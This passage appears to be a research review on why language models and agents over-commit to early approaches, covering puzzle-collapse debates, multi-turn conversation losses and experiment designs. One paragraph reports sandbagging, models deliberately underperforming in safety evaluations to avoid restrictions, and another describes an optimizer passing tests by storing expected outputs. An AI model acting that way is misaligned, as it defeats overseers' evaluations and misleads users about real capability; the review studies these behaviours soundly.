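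The comparison with the solver overstates how much poor tracking hurts a model, because the solver both finds and applies the swaps. Guo and colleagues also ran the training test on only one small model and ran the reasoning models at medium effort.

### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger without changing the rules. Many readers took the results as proof that these models give up or get stuck on hard problems. The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

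The models were o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model distilled from it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As the puzzles grew, accuracy declined and then fell to almost zero. The models' reasoning grew longer at first but became shorter near the point where accuracy collapsed, usually well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues also checked the solutions inside Claude's chains of thought. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a right answer early and then went on to wrong ones, and on moderately hard puzzles it found the right answer late. On the hardest puzzles, it often stuck to an early wrong answer until it stopped.

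Two of the experiments count against over-exploitation as the explanation, although falling effort and fixation are what it would produce. Splitting the same total budget across many separate attempts did not help the models solve the hardest puzzles. The models also failed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt supplied the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, which removed the need to explore other approaches.

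Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that the models fail at execution. They assume that small errors in attention add up over a task and cause a mistake once they cross a threshold. In the simplest version of their formula,

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate. If r is 0.0001 and c is the number of moves, accuracy is 92% for six disks, 46% for seven, 14% for eight and 4% for nine. The noise stays the same throughout, but because every extra disk doubles the number of moves, the result looks like a sudden collapse.

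To test this, Raju and Netrapalli gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled labels and an explicit rule for choosing the disk to move at each step. They asked for only the first c moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, following the predicted curve. The full formula has two adjustable numbers and can fit many smooth declines, so the fit alone is modest evidence. The formula also failed completely for ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but worked once the prompt forced that model to use a particular method.

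### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The earliest objections concerned the design of the Apple experiments. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that listing each move takes about 10 tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the full solution to a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 12 disks but not 13. Some models stopped on purpose, writing remarks such as "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and other models were usually right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to report reliable rates.

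The token limit cannot explain the collapse at seven to nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version that the models' first wrong move came early, at around move 40 of 255 for eight disks. A decision to shorten the list would explain missing moves, but not illegal ones. They also dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. On the short program, they replied that solving a puzzle with code does not measure step-by-step reasoning. The program is still informative about over-exploitation, because a model that can write it already has the right approach.

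Lawsen's other, stronger objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Shojaee and colleagues originally counted every answer to those cases as a failure. They later removed the cases and noted that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

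*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running ten trials for each setting. With a boat for four, the model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs, which takes up to 200 moves. It did worst with four and five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. So no single number of moves marks the limit of what the model can solve. The 100-pair puzzle is probably easier because its solution repeats a simple pattern with little to keep track of, while the smaller puzzles require search.

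On the Tower of Hanoi, asking for only a few moves at a time removed the output limit, but the model still struggled with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to fail at four disks. They often made legal moves back and forth without end, which looks like a failure to explore.

A transcript in *Circular Reasoning* (2026), a study of reasoning models that loop, shows how looping can be mistaken for over-exploitation. The model was asked to move 18 disks so that each disk's number of moves matched a Fibonacci number. It began sensibly, then repeated one sentence beginning "Wait, perhaps" again and again. But moving 18 disks takes at least 262,143 moves, and the first 18 Fibonacci numbers add up to only 6,764. No other approach would have solved the puzzle, and the model would have done better to recognise that it was impossible.

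The falling effort is harder to interpret. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues caution that the total number of tokens partly reflects when a run ends, since a run that makes an early mistake uses few tokens. They also found that the number of tokens per request fell once tasks exceeded the model's limit, which they interpret as a sign that it recognized the task was too hard. Stopping early can be sensible when a task has almost no chance of success.

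### What later models did on the puzzles

Newer models still collapse when puzzles become hard enough, though the point of collapse has moved. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level. GPT-5 Pro solved logic puzzles up to the sixth level, while most of the others failed from the third. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve a Rubik's Cube at the sixth level. No model was best on every puzzle, and all six failed the hardest water-jug puzzles.

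These results do not settle the cause, because Utsho and colleagues use "collapse" for any run that produces no complete, readable answer within its budget, including runs where the model ran out of space and runs where it had no idea what to do. The newest models they tested date from late 2025, so today's leading models may get further.

Changing how a model does a task can improve results more than changing the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the Tower of Hanoi to test reliability at each step. A 20-disk puzzle takes just over a million moves, so a model that makes occasional mistakes will almost certainly fail to finish. As the paper's title indicates, language models can complete a task of that length without an error. The models that "collapsed" at eight disks in 2025 were therefore not reliable enough over a long series of moves, and there is little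 sign that they failed to find a better approach.

### Information that arrives in pieces

Models also often fail to give up their first answer when a later message in a conversation changes the problem. For example, a user asks how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs and says that he makes 20 an hour, which suggests three hours. The next message adds that two melt every 15 minutes, which cuts the rate to 12 an hour and makes the answer five hours.

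In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. They split requests such as programming tasks and school mathematics problems into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. Performance was 39% lower on average than when models received the complete request in one message. When models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the request had not removed much information.

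Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each request, Laban and Hayashi ran ten conversations and compared the best and worst results. The best results fell by 16%, while the gap between the two more than doubled. Extra reasoning did not help, since o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the other models.

On programming and mathematics, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the exchange scored 30.9 out of 100, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Premature commitment explains part of this gap, but a model that waits also has more information when it first answers, so the comparison overstates the harm of answering early.

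Models can also lose track of information in long conversations. In one task, models updated a summary as each message added new documents. By the eighth message, 20% of the citations referred to the latest documents, but only 8% each to those from the second and third messages. An answer that ignores an alternative mentioned midway may look as if the model refused to consider it, when the model had stopped using that part of the text.

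Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models fail mainly because they misunderstand what the user wants, and that they do have the necessary ability. Training results support the claim about ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond in a conversation as they would if they saw the whole request at once. The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. No stronger model supplied the answers, so the skill was already there. The paper reports that in May 2026 even frontier models still performed worse in conversation than when given the whole request at once.

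### Aiming at a different target

A system may also stop improving because it has fully met the objective it optimizes, which differs from the user's goal. Suppose an optimizer scores programs on ten tests. A program that stores the ten expected outputs scores 10, while the first draft of a general solution scores 8. The optimizer keeps the stored outputs, and the score stays at 10 for the rest of the run. More exploration cannot raise the score because it is already at its maximum, though the result looks like a local optimum to the user. Sakana AI's search had a milder version of the problem, since a program could reproduce every worked example of a puzzle and still fail on the real question.

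The grader can also use a different standard from the one in the instructions. The task in Blocks World, another of Shojaee and colleagues' puzzles, is to find the shortest way to rearrange stacks of blocks, but the grader accepted any valid way. Lawsen notes that nearly shortest solutions are easy to compute but the shortest is much harder to find. A model that followed the instructions could therefore spend its whole budget looking for a shorter solution when its first one would have passed. Neither study measured how often this happened.

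Finally, a model may do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In safety evaluations, some models have answered below their ability when the context gave them a reason to, such as a warning that a high score would lead to restrictions. A sandbagging model may make few attempts and stop early, which can look lazy or unimaginative. More exploration would not help, because the model is not trying to find the best answer.

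### How the causes combine

Often several of these causes operate at once. Laban and Hayashi's conversations show how earlier text can strengthen an early commitment. They tried two ways of reminding models what the user had asked for, on four kinds of task:

| How the model received the details | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
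| One at a time, each message repeating the earlier details | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One at a time, then a final message repeating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the first and last rows, the model eventually has the complete list in one message. The main difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's own mistaken answers, and that conversation lowered scores by 14 to 18 points. Answers also tended to get longer as the models patched earlier ones. Even fully correct programs were 27% longer on average than correct programs written from a single message. This comes close to over-exploitation, because a fresh start with the same details would have done better. But how the model divides its attempts among approaches is only part of the problem, because the old text also affects any new approach it tries in the same conversation.

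Execution errors can make a good approach look bad. GPT-4o completes 22 exact steps without a mistake only about half the time, according to a curve fitted by Guo and colleagues. If it drops any approach after one failed attempt, it will abandon a correct approach of that length in about half of all runs. Allowing three attempts would reduce this to about one in eight, if the errors are independent. A system that executes poorly therefore has to try a new approach several times to judge it fairly. An optimizer that ranks first drafts against polished programs rarely allows this.

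The same curve can also justify staying with a familiar approach. Suppose the familiar approach takes 10 exact steps, and a better one takes 40 but gives an answer worth twice as much. GPT-4o would complete the first about 77% of the time and the second about 20%, so the familiar approach has the higher expected value per attempt, 0.77 against 0.40, and the model does well to stay with it. If the model also has a solver that completes the 40 steps 80% of the time, the better approach is worth 1.6, and staying with the familiar one becomes over-exploitation.

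## Experiments that separate over-exploitation from other causes

Researchers have to compare runs to show that a system over-exploits, because a single run contains only the choices the system made. Ideally, they change one thing and run the system again.

### What a record can reveal

It still makes sense to start with the record of a run. Researchers can count the approaches the system tried, find where results stopped improving, and check whether the system ever went back to an option it had dropped. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' measure of suffix failures and Ran and colleagues' three-part diagnosis both use such counts. These counts identify runs that may involve over-exploitation, but they do not show the cause.

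People who debug agents often read a failed run and mark the first mistake. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether such marks identify the step where the agent's chance of success fell. An agent built on Qwen3.6-27B attempted 150 software tasks. For 47 failed runs, the researchers reconstructed the agent's state at many steps, let it continue from each one at least eight times with its remaining budget, and measured how often it succeeded. They also asked four AI judges to name the first mistake in each run. The success rate did not fall at 66% of the steps the judges named, and only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest fall. The two newest judges also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

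The largest fall in success rate typically came 28% of the way through a run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned to the wrong part of the program. Its success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32, although a search looks harmless to a reader. In 30 of the runs, however, the success rate fell gradually over several steps, so there was no single moment of commitment.

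A model's internal activity can also mislead, because it can show which problems are hard without showing which attempts will fail. Several studies report that this activity predicts success after only a few tokens. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested this on 128 mathematics problems, each with 256 answers from one 7-billion-parameter model. A predictor that used the activity at the fourth token ranked a right answer above a wrong one 85% of the time when the two could come from different problems. When both came from the same problem, it did so 50% of the time, no better than chance.

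### Splitting the lost reward

An experimenter who knows the whole task can get more out of a record. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* splits an agent's lost reward into two parts:

exploration gap = R* − R_known

exploitation gap = R_known − R

R is the reward the agent earned in one episode, R* is the most it could have earned, and R_known is the most it could have earned by making perfect use of everything it had seen so far. The regret, R* − R, is the sum of two gaps, R* − R_known and R_known − R.

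Suppose the best route through a maze is worth 15, and an agent takes the best route it knows, worth 9. Its regret is 6, all of it from missing information. In the next episode the agent tries an unfamiliar passage and earns only 3, but it sees enough to learn of a route worth 12. Its regret doubles to 12, but the exploration gap, which is the difference between the best route and the best one it knows, falls from 6 to 3. The other 9 is the difference between the best route it now knows and what it earned while exploring.

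The researchers told models from 2024 to explore a grid of rooms containing balls of different values. The models could collect three balls per episode. The table shows their rewards in the last episode as shares of the best possible reward.

| Player | Regret | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
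| o1-mini | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Random moves | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

Mistral Large and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost similar amounts for nearly opposite reasons. Claude collected what it had found but missed much of the rest, while Mistral Large found nearly everything but didn't collect all of it. This exploitation gap is not necessarily a fault, since Mistral Large had been instructed to gather information.

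This method requires a program that can calculate R_known exactly, so it suits small deterministic tasks. It also doesn't show why information is missing. A large exploration gap could come from dividing effort poorly between exploration and exploitation, or from an agent that gets lost in a maze.

When scores are noisy, even a player who makes perfect use of the record can pick the wrong answer. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) therefore uses a slightly different split. In its simulated laboratory, a model has 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 protein variants, and it can use each one to test a new variant or re-test an old one. The *exploration loss* is the gap between the best variant overall and the best one the model measured. The *selection loss* is the gap between the best one it measured and the one it finally chose.

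On an artificial set of variants, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 spent 75% to 94% of their measurements on re-tests. A scripted rule that tried small changes to its best variant spent 24% on re-tests and chose better variants. Nearly all of the three models' loss was exploration loss. Even when the researchers removed the noise, so that a second reading could reveal nothing new, the three models spent at least half of their measurements on re-tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, re-tested too little. It spent only 14% of its measurements on re-tests and explored about as well as the scripted rule, but then often chose a variant that it had measured only once.

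### Runs that settle in the same way

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for early commitment by having agents built on Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions that require looking up facts, ten times each. At the fourth step, they measured how similar the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers from which it computes its next token, was across the ten runs. They call this convergence *representational commitment*. The more similar the states were, the less the runs varied in length, with a correlation of −0.35. The correlation was −0.65 for a Qwen model of about the same size and −0.83 for Llama on a second set of questions.

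The measure tracks stability rather than correctness. Average similarity was 0.90 on questions the agent nearly always got right and 0.93 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that chance could explain. On the harder half of the questions, the link with run length disappeared.

Shared evidence also explains much of the result. Runs that retrieve the same documents have similar contexts, so their hidden states and next steps are likely to be similar too. Overlap between the retrieved texts predicted the variation in run length better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. After Mehta and Datta controlled for that overlap, the hidden states did not detectably improve the prediction.

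They then told the agent at its third step to commit to a strategy. Its runs varied 28% less than runs that received filler text of the same length. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the filler and 92.3% with neither, and the gap between the instruction and the filler could be chance. The instruction made the agent more consistent but had little effect on its accuracy, so evidence that an agent has settled on a strategy is not enough to show that it has made a mistake.

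### What each cause predicts

An experimenter has to intervene to tell the causes apart. The table gives the result to expect from each cause acting alone. "Lost record" means the system can no longer properly use a long history.

| Intervention | Over-exploitation | Proposal failure | Execution failure | Evaluation failure | Lost record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More budget in the same run | Little gain | Little gain | Gain if the system retries | Little gain | Little gain or a loss |
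| Same total budget in restarts | Gain | Little change | Gain if errors are random | Little change | Gain |
| Forks from early and late points | Early forks do better | Neither succeeds | Forks from just before the error do better | Forks find the better answer, then drop it | Early forks do better |
| Factual summary in place of the full history | Little change | Little change | Little change | Gain if it averages noisy scores | Gain |
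| General warning to try something different | Gain | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Named alternative | Gain | Much larger gain than from a warning | System adopts it and fails | System tries it and drops it | Gain that may not last |
| Better answer offered for comparison | System takes it | System takes it | System takes it | System keeps the worse one | System takes it |
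| Outside checker | Little change | Little change | Gain if it locates errors | Gain | Little change |

No single experiment identifies over-exploitation. Restarts help both a system that over-exploits and one that has lost track of what it has already done. Suggesting a specific alternative helps both a system that neglects its good ideas and one that never has them. The strongest evidence is narrow coverage during a long run, together with a gain when the same system divides the same budget differently without new information. Neither finding is enough alone, because a narrow search may have settled on the right approach, and a gain may come from better luck when retrying the same approach.

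The TreeSearch results of JafariRaviz and colleagues come close to this pattern. Long runs followed a single chain, and four short runs did better because they entered several gateways.

Karim and Keon tested rival explanations one at a time, giving the three models that re-tested too much a different aid for each. The first was a running summary of every variant's readings, in case the models had lost track of them. The second was a note on how the values were built up from the letters, in case the models did not know where to look. The third was a list of ten untried variants, each one letter away from one of the model's three best, in case the models could not come up with new variants to try. The summary and the note changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points, while the list cut it sharply in all three models.

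On data from a real protein, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 measured an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different variants in a run of 60 measurements without the list of candidates. With the list, the value of their final choices rose by more than 3 points on a scale where the best variant is worth 8.76. Karim and Keon conclude that these models re-test variants because they run short of candidates, which would make this a proposal failure. That conclusion may be too generous to the models, because either could have done what the scripted rule did, which was only to guess at one-letter changes to its best variant. On the same protein, the rule's choice was worth 6.09, against 1.12 and 0.84 for the two models without the list.

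### An example with restarts

Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems with a budget of 100 per problem and 32% with a budget of 400. Quadrupling the budget adds two percentage points, so the long runs appear to waste most of it. An experimenter who can recognize a correct answer might replace each long run with four restarts of 100.

A 30% score at a budget of 100 doesn't show how much restarts would help. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of solving any problem, four restarts solve 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If the model always solves the same 30% of problems and never solves the rest, four restarts still solve 30%, slightly worse than the long run.

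| Chance of success per attempt | One run of 100 | Four restarts of 100 | One run of 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% on every problem | 30% | 76% | 32% |
| 100% on a fifth of the problems, 50% on another fifth, 0% on the rest | 30% | 39% | 32% |
| 100% on three tenths of the problems, 0% on the rest | 30% | 30% | 32% |

In the first row, the long runs use their extra budget very poorly. In the last row, dividing the budget better would not help, at least not through fresh attempts of this length.

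Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, give the general formula. If problem i has success rate p_i, the share of P problems solved at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1/P) × Σ (1 − p_i)^k.

For a given average success rate, repeated attempts solve the most problems when every problem has the same rate, so four restarts could solve at most 76% here. The more the rates differ, the less restarts help. If the rates range evenly from 0 to 1, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 10% after nine attempts. If every problem had a 50% rate, 0.2% would still be unsolved after nine attempts.

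An agent's success rate often varies a lot between tasks. Shen and colleagues ran their agent eight times on each of 150 software tasks, and it succeeded 68% of the time. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28, so eight attempts solved only 81% of the tasks. If every task had the same 68% success rate, four attempts would solve 99%. A weaker agent succeeded 34% of the time, and eight attempts solved 57% of the tasks, compared with the 96% expected if every task had the same success rate.

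An experimenter therefore has to run the system several times on each problem. Ten runs are usually enough to distinguish a problem the system solves 30% of the time from one it never solves, since a system with a 30% success rate fails ten times in a row only 3% of the time. Ten runs can't distinguish a 2% success rate from zero, but that difference hardly matters for a solver with four attempts.

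### Other reasons why restarts help

Per-problem rates show whether restarts would help, but not why. Suppose a model always uses the same approach, which fails 70% of the time because of random slips. Four restarts would solve 76% of the problems without any new approach. Comparing the approaches in the successful restarts with the approach in the failed long run shows why restarts helped. If the approaches differ, the model gained from exploring; otherwise it gained from retrying.

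A restart also clears the context, which helps a model that has lost track of a long record or keeps patching old mistakes. To test for this, an experimenter can give the model the same facts in a short table, without any advice, and let it continue. If the table alone improves the results, the model was probably having trouble with the long record.

The third rival explanation is that a single run leaves some of its budget unused. If an agent quits after using a quarter of its budget, four restarts use four times as much as the run they replace. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) reports that most of the gain from restarts came from this extra usage, and that the choice between one long run and several short ones depended on how much budget the agents left unused. A fair comparison therefore has to match the arms on the budget they use, rather than on their budget limits.

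Restarts can also do harm by throwing away useful work. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) studied coding agents with a cap of 75,000 tokens and tested 56 ways of restarting some runs after 20,000. Letting the runs continue solved more tasks at a lower cost than any of them. A restarted agent has only 55,000 tokens left and has to read the code again.

The relative value of revising and restarting can change during a run. For programs that control machines, *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) compared one more revision with one fresh start. Fresh starts gained more in the first few rounds, and the two were about equal from the fourth. Even so, using only single-round runs gave an average best score of 36.4 after 40 rounds, compared with 45.4 for the best mix of run lengths.

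### Forks from early and late points

A fork keeps a run's work up to a chosen step, so comparing forks from different steps can help locate the problem. If forks from step 5 often succeed and forks from step 30 never do, the run lost its chance of success between those steps. This comparison can mislead in two ways, though.

First, a continuation forked late in a chain of thought may succeed simply because little work remains. Bulut cut chains of thought from two small models at many points, let the model continue four times from each point with a fixed number of tokens, and noted where the success rate jumped, as it might after a moment of insight. Bulut then gave the models fresh attempts with as many tokens as the earlier text and the continuation combined. Only 1 of 178 model-problem pairs showed a clear advantage from the earlier text that a fresh attempt of moderate length could not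 match. In most other cases with a jump, the rest of the solution had become short enough to fit within the continuation's token limit.

Continuing from the earlier text still beat starting again in all nine cases where the token counts matched exactly, typically by 31 percentage points. With a larger budget, fresh attempts usually caught up.

Bulut's fresh attempts also separate two kinds of failure on problems that the models did not solve at once. As the budget per attempt rose from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, the share of these problems that Ministral-3 3B solved rose from 0% to 79%, while Gemma-4 E4B's share stayed between 10% and 12%. Ministral-3 needed more tokens and Gemma-4 lacked the ability, so neither result suggests over-exploitation.

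The second problem is that later forks have less budget left. Shen and colleagues repeated ten of their tests with the full budget at every point, and the step with the largest fall stayed within three steps of its original position in only six. In the other four it moved later, so part of the apparent loss came from the shrinking budget.

Shen and colleagues also used their forks to choose when to restart. They picked the first point where they estimated that a fresh start would succeed at least 10 percentage points more often than continuing, which came after seven steps on average. In 240 real restarts with the remaining budget, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing. They had predicted 45%, but the shortfall is expected because they chose the points partly for their favourable estimates. Restarting at the steps that the AI judges named lowered the expected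 success rate by 3 to 8 points.

This is fairly good evidence of premature commitment, because the agent did better without its first diagnosis, even with less budget and no new information. However, finding the right restart points took hundreds of continuations per run, so the agent could not have used this method itself.

Some failed runs have no correct beginning to keep. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for the first false equation in failed math solutions and found that at most 16% of them had a correct beginning before that equation. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) resampled from just before each failure and found that some runs recovered and others kept failing.

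### Warnings, hints and better answers

A test of a general warning needs a plain retry as a control. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, a model fixed 18.5% of 1,068 failures when it was given a diagnosis of its error and asked to try again, and 15.1% when it retried without the diagnosis. Without the control, the diagnosis would have seemed about five times as effective as it was.

*TraceGraph* (2026) uses a stricter design. When a coding agent appears stuck, software saves its files and conversation, then resumes from that state three times, once unchanged, once at a higher temperature, and once with a note drawn only from the agent's own recent log. All three runs start from the same state and none is given the solution, so any difference between them comes from the change or from chance. However, the note calls for a narrow, minimal fix, so that run tests better diagnosis rather than exploration.

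If naming an alternative helps a system much more than a warning does, the system probably could not have come up with the alternative itself. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) took failed proof attempts and gave the model a sketch of the proof, either at the start or after it had already reasoned at length without one. An Opus model from Anthropic solved 20 of the attempts with either kind of sketch and 3 without, so it could carry out the proofs but rarely found them on its own. If its earlier reasoning had kept it from changing approach, the late sketch should have helped less than the early one, but both helped equally.

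A hint that gives only the first step of an approach can distinguish failing to start the approach from failing to finish it. After a model failed at a problem, *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) gave it the first step of an approach that was certain to work. The model completed that approach 17.6% of the time with the hint and never without it. It solved the problem by any method 22.7% of the time with the hint and 11.7% without. The model still failed in most cases, so getting started was only one of its difficulties.

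An experimenter can test evaluation by adding a better answer, unmarked, to the system's own candidates. If the system keeps its worse answer, it has an evaluation problem. When scores are noisy, the test should include extra measurements. Karim and Keon replayed Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and replaced the last round of new variants with re-tests of its top candidates, which recovered about 23% of its selection loss. Applying the same selection rule to the original readings gained almost nothing, so the benefit came from the new measurements. Four re-tests were too few for a run that had measured dozens of variants only once.

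### A design that could settle the question

To test directly for over-exploitation, an experimenter should change only how the system divides its budget between exploration and exploitation. One way is to save runs at points chosen in advance, then continue copies of each with the same remaining budget, divided differently.

| Arm | What happens after the saved point |
| --- | --- |
| Continue | The system goes on as before |
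| New attempt | At fixed intervals, software asks for a new attempt of any kind |
| New approach | At the same intervals, software asks for an approach that the run has not used, which the system must think of |
| Named approach | At the same intervals, software names an approach that is known to work |
| Restart | A fresh run starts without the earlier record |

The important comparison is between "new attempt" and "new approach". Both arms have the same history, interruptions and number of tries, so retries and long contexts should affect them about equally. If "new approach" does better on average, the system was giving too little of its budget to alternatives it could produce itself. If only the named approach helps, the system has trouble coming up with good alternatives. If "new attempt" already beats "continue", the system gains from trying again, whatever the approach.

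Whoever labels the approaches should not know the scores or the experimental arm, because people otherwise tend to see new ideas in the attempts that succeeded. The saved points also have to include runs that would have succeeded without intervention, because forced exploration sets those runs back, and an experiment on failed runs alone would not measure that effect.

Such an experiment needs about 350 independent runs per arm to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% at the 5% significance level. Using the same saved points in every arm can reduce that number. The result holds only for the budget tested, because exploration helps less when less of the budget remains.
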